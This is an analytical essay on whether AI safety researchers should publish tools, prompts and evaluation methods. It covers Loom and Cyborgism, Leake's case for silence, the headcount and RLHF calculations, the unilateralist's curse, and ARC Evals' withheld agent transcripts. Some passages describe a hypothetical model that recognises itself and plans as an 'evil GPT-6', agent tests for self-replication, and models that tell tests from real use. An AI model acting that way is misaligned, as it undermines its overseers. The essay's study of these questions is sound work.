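Kees and janus would begin with mild measures and tighten them if they seemed too weak, whereas Conjecture began with secrecy and loosened it by vote. Tightening works only on what a group hasn't released yet, so closing the newer Looms didn't affect the 2021 code, which was already public. *Cyborgism* also doesn't specify who decides that a mild barrier has failed, or on what evidence, although it ends by warning about the unilateralist's curse.

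Kees and janus conceded that they expected a "strong inverse relationship" between how well the barriers work and how much the methods speed up research. For example, suppose a tool takes ten hours to set up. Most people won't bother if it saves them half an hour a week, because they would need 20 weeks to recover the setup time. If it saves ten hours a week, they recover that time in one week, and an awkward installation deters hardly anyone. Keeping the source closed has the same weakness, because a company will gladly have a programmer spend a month copying a tool that doubles its researchers' output, but not one that adds 2%.

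How much a tool for alignment research also helps capabilities research depends on how similar the two kinds of research are. A tool that improved philosophical argument but not training runs could be very useful to alignment researchers and of no interest to anyone else. Kees and janus hoped to find such tools, since alignment research in 2023 was wordy and often had little contact with experiment, while capabilities research relied on quick trial and error. But they expected most of what they built to help both, and they noted that people who progress mainly by trial and error may have a lot to gain from thinking better.

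One commenter doubted that the tools would speed anything up very much, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tool makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When f is one third, the factor cannexceed 1.5, however large s is. The commenter thought the human would be the slow part and would have been very surprised by even a 50% gain. If that is right, a release matters less for both kinds of researcher.

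janus's own experience up to then points the same way. GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, and Kees and janus admitted that most of the evidence for their approach was anecdotal. By their own reasoning, mild barriers would have worked quite well in 2023, mainly because the tools did not yet do very much. They expected the next generation of models to be more useful, and the barriers would have weakened accordingly.

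### Reasons for holding back

*Cyborgism* cites the risk of speeding up capabilities as a reason to restrict future tools, but nobody gives that as the reason the newer Looms were closed. The guide and janus's comments mention other reasons, which call for different precautions.

Text about language models can end up in the training data of later ones. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, janus expanded on another person's remark that public discussion was a "minor infohazard". The concern was that the more people post samples of GPT's writing or describe its habits, such as repeating itself, the more likely a future GPT is to recognise what it is from its own output. janus called this passing the mirror test. GPT-3 already sometimes inferred that it was GPT-2 when it began to loop.

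janus thought such recognition could matter a great deal. A model that continues a story as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, will act on the facts of a film. A hypothetical GPT-6 that takes itself for an evil GPT-6 can make plans that fit its real situation, including its real strengths and limits. Mistaking itself for a weaker model might hold it back, since most of what it had read would concern earlier systems.

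This hazard comes from transcripts and essays, so keeping code secret would not reduce it. A group that took the hazard seriously could release Loom and keep its best conversations off the web. But janus did not recommend silence. janus ends the comment by calling any plan that depends on hiding a truth from an AI "intrinsically risky". janus also recommended a particular base model to readers on the same forum and kept publishing samples and descriptions for years.

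Skill is hard to publish for a different reason. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes generating several continuations (usually under five, but sometimes about a hundred), choosing one, moving on by a paragraph or less, and repeating. The largest tree of continuations came to roughly 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300. janus wrote little of this by hand and controlled the text mostly by choosing. Prompts were pieces of this long history, so a copied prompt would carry over only a small part of the method.

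janus calls the resulting skill tacit knowledge, credits long sessions with GPT-3 for an early grasp of chain-of-thought, and presents all this as an advantage in understanding AI. It was not something to guard. The plan in *Cyborgism* was to train more alignment researchers to do the same, and three months later *The Compleat Cybornaut* put part of the skill into numbers. It recommends a temperature between 0.5 and a little over 1, with mostly gibberish above 1.5. Users should ask for five to ten continuations near the root of a tree and fewer than three further in. The team behind it also hoped to produce a library of prompts by subject, so that newcomers would not spend hours finding their own.

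Several readers of *Cyborgism* raised the danger to users, which is closer to the personal sense of "infohazard". One, who had built and shelved a similar tool with branches, warned of lost sleep and of a state in which users' own thoughts blend with the generated text. janus agreed that only psychologically resilient people should work this way, but nobody in the exchange proposed withholding the software from the public for that reason.

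Sometimes someone else decided what a researcher could release. OpenAI gave a few researchers access to the base version of GPT-4, and janus posted impressions of it, drawn mostly from Discord messages, while still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's outputs. janus did offer anyone who wanted them the code and exact prompts from a test of whether the model could identify who had written a forum comment. The model assigned a probability of about 92% to the writer Gwern Branwen for one of Branwen's comments, and about 6% to Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, for one of hers.

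Other people in the thread soon tried the idea on models that any customer could use. One reader's versions produced Branwen's name in nine of ten tries with a GPT-3.5 model and in all ten with the public GPT-4. Branwen is an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, and the public models may have had different training cut-offs. Still, these readers adapted a base-model technique to ordinary chat models with very little effort. OpenAI's restriction covered the outputs of one model and could not have kept the method from spreading.

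### Should such tools be open?

A programmer who had built a note-taking tool for working with language models set out the case for releasing it in *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, written after OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024. The only goal was to reduce the risk of extinction. The programmer argued that poor interfaces hide what models can do, so public debate falls behind reality, and expressed this as a formula:

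discourse lag = model capability × (gain from the best possible interface − gain from current interfaces)

Suppose a model has a capability of 10 in invented units, the best possible interface would multiply its usefulness by 3, and current interfaces multiply it by 1. The lag is 20. An open tool that raises the current multiplier to 2 cuts the lag to 10. If the model's capability then doubles and interfaces stay the same, the lag returns to 20. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities, but the formula implies that an overhang grows with every new model even if nobody hides anything.

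The programmer compared this overhang to a dam that will burst. Staying quiet would help only if nobody else would ever build good tools, and the programmer did not claim to be the only person who could. The programmer therefore thought it better to let people see early what a person and a model can do together, while there is time to make policy, raise money and set up institutions. The formula has no term for what capabilities researchers would do with the same tool. The programmer addressed that risk separately, arguing that alignment work consists mostly of reading, writing and persuading, while capabilities work consists of code and experiments, for which good AI tools already existed. The programmer conceded that there are exceptions, such as interpretability, which looks much like other AI research.

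Before publishing, the programmer showed a draft to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and included its objections in the post. Claude objected that people who see what AI can do might decide to build more of it. It also pointed out that many researchers already believe in the danger and work on capabilities anyway, so disbelief may not be the obstacle. The programmer could not find a good answer to these objections.

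Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment group Orthogonal, replied that widely available tools would help people building dangerous AI more than they would help people trying to prevent it. Leake was not certain of this claim, which was part of a wider case against spreading insights about AI. Leake wanted alignment researchers to have easier access to tools than the general public had. The programmer answered that others would find out sooner or later, perhaps because a moderately superhuman AI would build the tools. Leake agreed that this was inevitable, but thought the world would be in much more danger by then, and that any delay would give more time to solve alignment.

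Both expected such tools to become widely available eventually, but they disagreed about how people would use the time before then. Leake thought a delay would give more time to researchers who already understand the problem. The programmer thought it would give everyone else less warning. Neither effect is very large if someone else would build an equivalent tool within weeks, and the record of Loom's imitators suggests that this is roughly true for simple tree interfaces. The disagreement matters more for a tool that would take a skilled team a year to build.

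Leake's reply partly changed the programmer's mind. Good tools let people experiment, and experiments can lead to unplanned discoveries. The programmer's example was o1, whose training drew on chain-of-thought, a trick that users had found by playing around about four years earlier. This weakens the claim that a writing tool mostly helps writers, because its users may find techniques that developers then train into models. The same can happen with closed tools if users publish what they find. The programmer now thought that a tool should overwhelmingly favour alignment before anyone opened it. They later reported that the question of which side gains more was too difficult to answer, and moved on to other subjects.

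### What later projects did

*The Compleat Cybornaut* suggested controlling how a tool is used instead of controlling its release. An interface could check each instruction a researcher sends to a model and ask them to confirm any that would make the model act as an agent. It might also alert managers or regulators when someone deliberately sends risky prompts, and it could look for requests from several users that are harmless alone but dangerous together. This would let a group share a powerful tool without relying on every user's judgement, but only while the group runs the software, because anyone with the source code can delete the check.

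*Pantheon*, a later tool from the same cyborgism project, had no such check. *Pantheon Interface* (2024) describes a program in which the user types a stream of thoughts and AI characters comment on them. A character usually drafts a long list of possible remarks, then narrows it down over several hidden steps. Users can open those steps and read the model's full input, so the release disclosed the prompts as well as the code. Anyone with an OpenAI key could use the program on a public website for very roughly a dollar an hour.

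Releasing *Pantheon* went against both of the milder measures in *Cyborgism*, since it was a public demonstration and worked almost immediately. The developers wrote that they had considered the harms of open-sourcing it and expected them to be "fairly minimal", without giving their reasoning. That is plausible, because *Pantheon* is designed to make a person think, and little of its output would be useful without that person. It also depended less on unusual base-model skills than the developers had intended, because their base-model characters produced nonsense when given real users' text, and ordinary chat models took over most of the work. They chose the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. That requirement doesn't cover a company's internal use, so the license would not slow down a capabilities lab.

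Meanwhile, other programmers made Loom-style tools that were easier to use than the original. The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* produces a set of branches with a single keyboard shortcut. Obsidian Stats counted 5,970 downloads of it by May 2026, a small number for a free tool in a popular program. Rust Digger's *weave* page describes another tree-writing program in the style of Loom, with ready-made installers and support for models that run locally. Once these tools existed, keeping the original hard to use could protect very little, although the plugin's download count suggests that few people wanted a tree of continuations in the first place.

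In 2025 janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs, a non-profit institute in San Francisco that studies language models as possible minds. It describes itself as open source and promises to release methods, data and raw material "where feasible". One of its projects published transcripts of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about the prospect of being retired. These transcripts are the kind of text janus's mirror-test comment was about, since they record distinctive model behaviour that may end up in later models' training data. Anima Labs lists the loop between outputs and training data among its subjects of study, but doesn't present it as a reason to keep transcripts private.

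Anima Labs' software is open too. The lab's *Connectome Ecosystem* overview includes download commands for Arc, which lets users branch conversations and sample many replies to the same message, much as Loom does for base models. Arc also runs on a public website and gives access to models that their developers have retired. Another project, Connectome, is a framework for agents with long-term memory, and one of its applications can run groups of subordinate agents.

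Connectome is hard to reconcile with *Cyborgism*, which treated better agents as the danger and long-term coherence as one of the things agents still lacked. Anima Labs justifies building the framework as a way to study long-running agents, which it considers important for safety, alignment and model welfare. By 2026 companies were selling capable agents, so another open framework probably added less risk than it would have in 2023, though Anima Labs does not make that argument.

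The circle still holds some things back informally. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) is based on a long discussion that a visiting researcher recorded with three members in November 2025. They all agreed beforehand to publish "whatever was publishable". The account, published the following April, does not explain what would have made a passage unpublishable or who would have decided.

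## Estimating whether a publication helps alignment more than capabilities

Conjecture's policy and the barriers in *Cyborgism* both depend on somebody judging whether a release would do more good than harm, but neither explains how. Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal thought a release would almost always do more harm. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) asked people who post on LessWrong to publish an idea only if it would help alignment more than capabilities, so a real alignment result could still fail the test.

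### The case for silence

Leake thinks that building a superintelligence (an AI far more able than any person) with good aims is much harder than building one at all. On this view, alignment researchers have to finish before anyone builds one without good aims, so a discovery that speeds up both alignment and capabilities may leave them no better off.

Capabilities research also has more people and far more money, so most of those who could use a published idea will use it to build stronger systems. Leake believed very little research helps only alignment, because a design for an aligned system is a few changes away from an unaligned one and people make mistakes when they build it. Work that makes models more helpful was a particular worry, because a more helpful model helps anyone who uses it.

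Leake added that if people who take alignment seriously reason better on average, they are more likely to have already worked out what they need, so publication would help their rivals more. Leake offered no evidence for this.

Some work has to be done in sequence, so adding people doesn't shorten it much. Leake thinks alignment has more of this work than capabilities does. A year's delay would then help alignment more, even if secrecy made its researchers less productive.

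Leake argued that even when an idea is already partly public, which people often cite to defend a post, it is better not to make it more widely known. Drawing attention to a known idea can spread it further, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Leake also suspected, with some doubt, that telling people how powerful AI is leads more of them to build it than it deters.

Leake told authors that only the direction of a post's effect matters, so they shouldn't excuse a post because its effect would be small. This is the weakest step in the argument, because most posts help both alignment and capabilities a little. The direction then depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can know that without estimating both.

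Leake knew of no good place to share AI research privately, and so advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI if they found that too difficult. Leake exempted posts that teach better reasoning and, in the comments, also favoured research on what goals to give an AI. Leake later described the milder aim of getting people to consider whether to publish, because many post by default.

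### Replies from other researchers

Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, was sympathetic to caution but thought Leake had underestimated how hard it is to advance capabilities. He argued that most papers make no real progress, and that someone with a good idea must still persuade busy people who already believe in their own plans, which rarely works without a strong reputation. Gao thought that ideas are easy to come up with and that the valuable thing is knowing which ones are correct.

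That reply applies better to abstract proposals than to prompts. A reader can test a new prompt in an afternoon, on the task they care about, without trusting its author. Kojima and colleagues published a one-sentence prompt with the scores it produced, so readers got both the idea and evidence that it worked.

The safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that very few capabilities insights, if any, had come from alignment work. He asked Leake for examples and suggested that a trusted third party could check any that were too dangerous to publish. Leake's argument for secrecy is hard for anyone else to assess if the evidence for it is also secret.

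Chan also doubted that alignment researchers need less outside help than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can change a model and soon see whether its prediction error falls. Someone with a theory about deceptive models has almost no such tests and depends more on criticism from colleagues. The difference is smaller in prompting research, because safety testers also get scores.

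Another commenter called Leake's advice "undignified". They wrote that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that good people think badly in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. They had recently published posts about the basics of deep learning and believed that writing them had improved their own understanding and their readers'. They asked whether Leake would draw the line at music generators, models of primate vision, or Turing. A reply told them to keep working but to discuss the work only in private messages.

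Fear can also distort the estimate. Someone else in the thread observed that a researcher too scared to test an idea may keep overestimating it. Many clever ideas in deep learning have turned out to be useless, and a researcher who never runs the experiment doesn't find out whether theirs is one of them.

### The headcount arithmetic

A commenter named Ryan estimated how withholding safety research would affect both fields. He assumed that at least ten people work on capabilities for each one who works on safety, and that both groups are equally good. If every safety researcher switched entirely to capabilities work, capabilities progress would rise by less than 10%. If they stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this halved their speed, safety progress would fall by 50%. Publishing safety research should help capabilities less than switching sides would, so under these assumptions,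 not publishing would slow safety progress five times as much as it could slow capabilities progress.

To see how far this depends on the numbers, let R be the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher, and s the fraction by which silence slows safety work. Let q be how much one safety researcher's publications help capabilities, where 1 means as much as a full-time capabilities researcher would. Publishing then speeds up capabilities by q/R. Suppose that what matters is the speed of safety relative to capabilities. That ratio is 1/(1 + q/R) with publishing and 1 − s with silence, so silence is better only when

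q > R · s / (1 − s)

Ryan's figures give a threshold of 10, meaning each safety researcher's papers would have to help capabilities as much as ten people working on capabilities full time.

| Assumption | R | s | Silence is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan's figures | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Equal numbers on both sides | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| A count of the whole field | 300 | 50% | 300 |
| Silence hurts safety work more | 10 | 80% | 40 |
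| Private sharing keeps most of the benefit | 10 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Silence hardly matters to safety work | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

The 300 comes from an old estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which compared 300 technical safety researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. Most of those 100,000 do nothing that brings powerful AI closer, so the relevant ratio of capabilities to safety researchers is smaller. The same essay counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 staff at the company.

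Leake treated the imbalance in numbers as a reason for silence, but in this calculation a larger imbalance favours publishing, because each safety researcher accounts for a smaller share of total progress. Leake could answer that an idea, unlike an extra worker, can speed up everyone who reads it. If it makes every capabilities researcher 1% faster, capabilities research speeds up by 1% whether the field has a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand. Ryan's limit still holds if safety papers are no more useful to capabilities research than ordinary capabilities papers are, but not if a few of them are far more useful.

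The result is more sensitive to s, for which nobody in the thread had a measurement. At ten to one, and with q as high as 1, silence is the better choice if it slows safety work by less than about 9%. Private channels therefore matter a lot, because if trusted colleagues can still read one another's work and the loss falls from 50% to 10%, the threshold drops from 10 to about 1. Several commenters doubted that any group large enough to be useful could prevent leaks, and Conjecture's leak arithmetic partly supports that doubt.

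Sequential work can also reduce the loss. Suppose alignment would take 20 years, including 15 years of sequential thinking that secrecy doesn't slow. If secrecy halves the speed of the remaining work, those five years become ten and the total rises to 25. Safety work as a whole then slows by only 20%, and the threshold falls to 2.5. But this example favours Leake, because secrecy would also slow the sequential part if each step depended on reading somebody else's last result.

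Ryan's calculation is about a whole field that stops publishing, but an author usually decides about one paper. If 100 papers contribute equally to the half of safety progress that depends on publishing, withholding one of them reduces safety progress by 0.5%. It is therefore worth withholding if publishing it would speed up capabilities by slightly more than 0.5%, which in a field of 1,000 capabilities researchers equals the work of five people. One unusually useful technique can meet that threshold while the other 99 papers should still be published. That technique would have to double the speed of capabilities research to justify withholding all 100.

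### Human-feedback training as a test case

A participant in the thread thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was already such a technique. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and according to the commenter, it let OpenAI turn odd text predictors into a generally useful product. Ryan was sceptical. He thought safety-minded people may well have sped up AI, but mostly by working on capabilities directly.

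*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some of which Paul Christiano led at OpenAI. He wanted to study harder methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. All of these methods involve learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. Somebody had to get RLHF, the simple version, working before anyone could see where it failed. He also believed that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that avoiding it would leave an overhang.

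Christiano roughly estimated the harm from his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He thought this work probably put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

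Even an effect of a few days shows how unevenly researchers contribute. If 10,000 people were working on capabilities then, 0.3% would equal the average output of 30 of them. That is well above Ryan's threshold of 10, although it covers all of Christiano's work on these projects, not only what he published. He may also have contributed far more to alignment than an average safety researcher, in which case publishing could still have been right.

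Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the harm was much larger. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, at least half of it due to RLHF.

Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He gave more weight to ChatGPT's conversational format and to how easily the public could use it. GPT-3 had also improved more than people realised, and they would probably have noticed when GPT-4 came out even if ChatGPT had never appeared.

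Part of the disagreement was about the total effect of releasing ChatGPT. Habryka put yearly AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly towards AGI and because he feared a race between two huge companies. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, its share is four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute much less than his total to RLHF, since he expected a substitute to work nearly as well.

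They also disagreed about what developers would have built otherwise. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and called it economically unviable, though he was relying on someone else's guesses about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT, or something equally good, anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his team was poor evidence of what other people would have done.

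The benefit to alignment is just as uncertain. The commenter who mentioned Schulman said that most follow-up work to RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only on later models. They had expected the harder methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and were off by about two orders of magnitude. If so, safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF without losing much. The harm would also be smaller if Christiano is right, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, that heavier investment now slows progress later.

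RLHF is therefore a plausible but unproven exception to Ryan's rule. For interface techniques, the most interesting part of the exchange is Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT. If he is right, making an existing model easy to talk to contributed more to ChatGPT's impact than RLHF did.

### A prompt, a program and an idea

Christiano's method of converting a speed-up into days can also help with smaller decisions. The harm from publishing is roughly the speed-up it gives capabilities research, multiplied by the time until others would have found the same thing. An author can estimate the benefit to alignment the same way and compare the two. The invented figures below illustrate which questions matter.

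Anyone with access to a model could use the invented exam-script prompt, including product teams and safety testers. If it speeds up capabilities research by 0.5% and somebody else would post a similar prompt in three months, publishing it brings capabilities forward by about 11 hours. If it also makes alignment research 2% faster over the same period, alignment gains nearly two days. The author can't withdraw the prompt once people have copied it, but a newer model may soon make it useless.

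Sending the prompt only to safety testers might keep most of that benefit and avoid most of the harm. Whether this is worth the effort depends mainly on the assumption that others would take three months to find the prompt. If it is an obvious variation on known prompts, others may find it in days, and the effort of keeping it secret would outweigh any harm prevented.

A program can have narrower uses. Loom mainly attracted writers and people who study base models, and imitators needed only weeks to rebuild it. If a tool took a year to reproduce and sped up capabilities research by the same 0.5%, it would advance that research by 1.8 days, four times the harm from the prompt. A group that runs the tool on its own server can shut it down later, but it can't recall copies of source code it has published.

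ChatGPT shows that interfaces can have large effects. Its chat window suited almost everyone, while a tree of continuations takes patience to use and appeals to few people. A group estimating the effect of an interface should therefore ask how many people would start using models because of it, as well as how much it would help existing users.

The harm from publishing general ideas varies the most. Suppose an idea has a one in ten chance of being right, and if right would make capabilities research 5% faster for the two years before others would have thought of it. The expected harm is about 3.7 days of acceleration, but the actual harm would be either nothing or more than a month. By Gao's reasoning, most readers will ignore such an idea until someone shows that it works, so the author can compromise by describing the idea and withholding the successful experiment, though publishing either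 is irreversible.

All of these estimates depend heavily on when somebody else would make the same discovery, and authors are badly placed to judge that. They may think a technique is more original than it is because they have just found it, or think it obvious because they want to publish.

### When several people can publish

The problem gets worse when several people know the same technique and each can release it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group will publish too often even if every member is unbiased and wants only the common good.

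Suppose five researchers have separately found the exam-script prompt, and publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. They estimate the value at −2.0, −1.7, −1.1, −0.6 and +0.4. The average is exactly right, but the fifth researcher sees a benefit and posts the prompt. When each researcher decides alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the prompt is published.

In the general model each estimate equals the true value V plus a random error, and the errors are independent. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the probability that at least one of n people will publish is

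P = 1 − F(−V)ⁿ

If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person deciding alone mistakenly publishes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. If the five decide by majority vote, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 3%.

Auctions have the same structure. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also notes that the winner may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate.

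A person deciding alone can make a similar correction by asking what the release is probably worth if everyone else who has the technique has considered publishing it and decided not to. In an example where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Few authors can measure value this precisely, but the correction clearly favors publishing less, and it grows with the number of people who could publish.

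Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing the evidence, deferring to an existing institution, or holding a vote. When the evidence is itself the secret, sharing it spreads the secret. Someone who can't contact the other holders can imagine how they would vote and follow the majority. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, because height is unrelated to optimism.

These remedies work only if other people adopt them. Suppose 20 people have found a harmful prompt and 19 follow their own estimates. With the same value and errors as before, somebody will publish 96% of the time even if the twentieth stays silent. This situation is realistic for prompting techniques because many models are public. Because of the curse, a lone researcher has reason to doubt their own enthusiasm, but their restraint may also achieve very little.

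Conjecture's unanimity rule creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also describe, because the most pessimistic member decides whether to publish. If publishing is worth +1 and five members must all see a benefit, they will approve it only 42% of the time. A majority vote would approve it about 97% of the time.

Assuming that people judge independently often overstates the unilateralist's curse. People who read the same forum tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them may be closer to one independent opinion than to five. A vote among them also can't correct a mistake they share.

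*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects on historical grounds, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra rashness may have helped. They think science now has much less of that restraint because it gives prizes and honours to whoever publishes first.

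## Reporting evaluations that depend on prompts and agent designs

When evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, their techniques are part of the evidence for their results, so they can't decide whether to disclose the two separately. Anyone checking a claim that a model can't do something needs to know how the testers prompted it, which tools it had and how many tries it got, but infohazard policies tend to remove those details.

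### Why a score needs its method

Suppose an evaluator gets 52% with the invented exam-script prompt and publishes the score without the prompt. Another group reruns the test with an ordinary prompt and gets 40%. The second group can't tell whether the evaluator made a mistake, the developer changed the model, or the difference in prompts lowered the score.

Missing details about prompts and agent designs weaken negative results more than positive ones. A single transcript can prove that a model is able to complete a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with another prompt. Developers rely on negative results when they argue that a model is safe to release.

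*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented model to illustrate how scores depend on the test set-up. The model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when testers also give it a larger budget and count the best of five answers. In another invented example, evaluators treat any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If that threshold applied to the first model, testers would clear it in the first two set-ups but investigate further in the third.

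*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case where the answer format, rather than the prompt, affected the comparison between two models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, which made the test, required models to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. A reader who saw only the 59% scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

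### What ARC Evals withheld in August 2023

ARC Evals had to choose how much of its method to disclose when it released its first public report in early August 2023. The team had tested agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023), the paper version of the report, reports that four simple agents attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest.

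The August release left out transcripts of the runs, details of the agents, and detailed discussion of what they did well or badly. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains that the team worried its research could help people build more capable agents. It already had an example in Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal over many steps. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, told the team he was inspired by a description of ARC Evals' tests in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for such programs, had appeared earlier and independently. Withholding transcripts would not have prevented Auto-GPT, because a description was enough to inspire Richards.

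ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk overall and that most people with a stake in the decision would approve. However, some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and the team chose to be cautious "for the time being". This gave a minority of reviewers something close to a temporary veto, like the one Conjecture's rules gave any member of a secret project. Other safety evaluators could ask for the unpublished material, and the team planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers.

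The missing details affected discussion of the report. One of its tasks was to find two people who had joined a company in the past six months, along with their email addresses. A reader signed up for a commercial browser agent and in about 20 minutes had the addresses of two recent hires at a former employer, although they had joined within the past seven months instead of six. The reader argued that ARC Evals had tested whether its own agents could reliably do a task, when the important question was whether any agent could.

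The team replied that the report did not claim GPT-4 was incapable of the tasks. It said better results were almost certainly possible, because it had run its agents only once, at temperature zero, and had stopped letting people fix small errors that could ruin a nearly finished run. These explanations are reasonable, but the reader had no transcripts to check them against.

The team lifted some of the restrictions after about five months. By January 2024, a revised version of *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* included the agents' prompts and links to full transcripts, which readers needed to assess the original findings. The team, by then called METR, had still not published the agents' code. The revision also warns that the results set no upper limit on the risk.

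### Christiano's case for sharing more

Paul Christiano, who had helped start the evaluations project, thought it should share considerably more. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He wanted evaluators to publish their tasks, their results and frank accounts of what agents do well and badly. He also accepted releasing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

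Christiano mainly worried that AI would take people by surprise. A developer who underestimates a model may spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI systems can do. He believed a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

He expected publication to have a smaller effect on the speed of AI progress. The people most eager to build larger models were already short of computing power and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed them up less and less. They also knew their models well from daily use, whereas written results would mostly inform outsiders. He doubted that techniques such as chain-of-thought depended on any one group's disclosures.

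He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If sharing reduced risk by 20%, for example, acceleration would add back 2 to 4 points, for a net reduction of 16 to 18. Sharing would do net harm only if he had overestimated the ratio by a factor of more than five.

That guess is about capabilities information in general, and it is harder to defend for prompts and agent designs. An official doesn't need to read an agent's prompts to learn that it failed to copy itself to a new server, while a company building agents could use those prompts the same day. The best reason to publish them is that other evaluators can then check the result, find out why the agent failed and try to do better. Those evaluators do benefit, but they are far fewer than the people Christiano had in mind when he wrote about public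 understanding.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a related conclusion from a mathematical model of a technology race in which competitors can cut corners on safety to get ahead. When luck matters a great deal, no competitor takes dangerous risks, whatever it knows about its rivals. When luck matters somewhat less, the race is most dangerous if capabilities are private. It is most dangerous with publicly known capabilities only when the more capable competitor is very likely to win. The model covers knowledge of how capable a rival is but not of how to copy its methods, so it supports publishing scores more than prompts.

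### The overhang calculation

Christiano also questioned whether faster progress on agents was harmful at all. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, an overhang of cheap improvements was building up, and a later rush of investment would lead to those improvements being made quickly. Making some of them sooner would slow progress later.

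He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and was sympathetic to estimates between 0 and 0.9 days. He also thought a later day might be worth twice as much as a day now, "and in many cases much more", because researchers will be able to study more dangerous systems directly and governments will take the problem more seriously.

Let r be the number of days returned for each day of acceleration, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net value of accelerating by one day is

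v · r − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero, so the trade breaks even. Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner, but people have exchanged a less useful day for half of a more useful one.

| Days returned later | Net value if a later day is worth 2 | Net value if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

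The trade gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a present day at the top of Christiano's range and loses a full day at the bottom. Valuing later time more highly helps only if some time is regained. The column for a value of 4 reflects his view of policy work. He thought one day of it in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years before, and he expected the value to double several more times.

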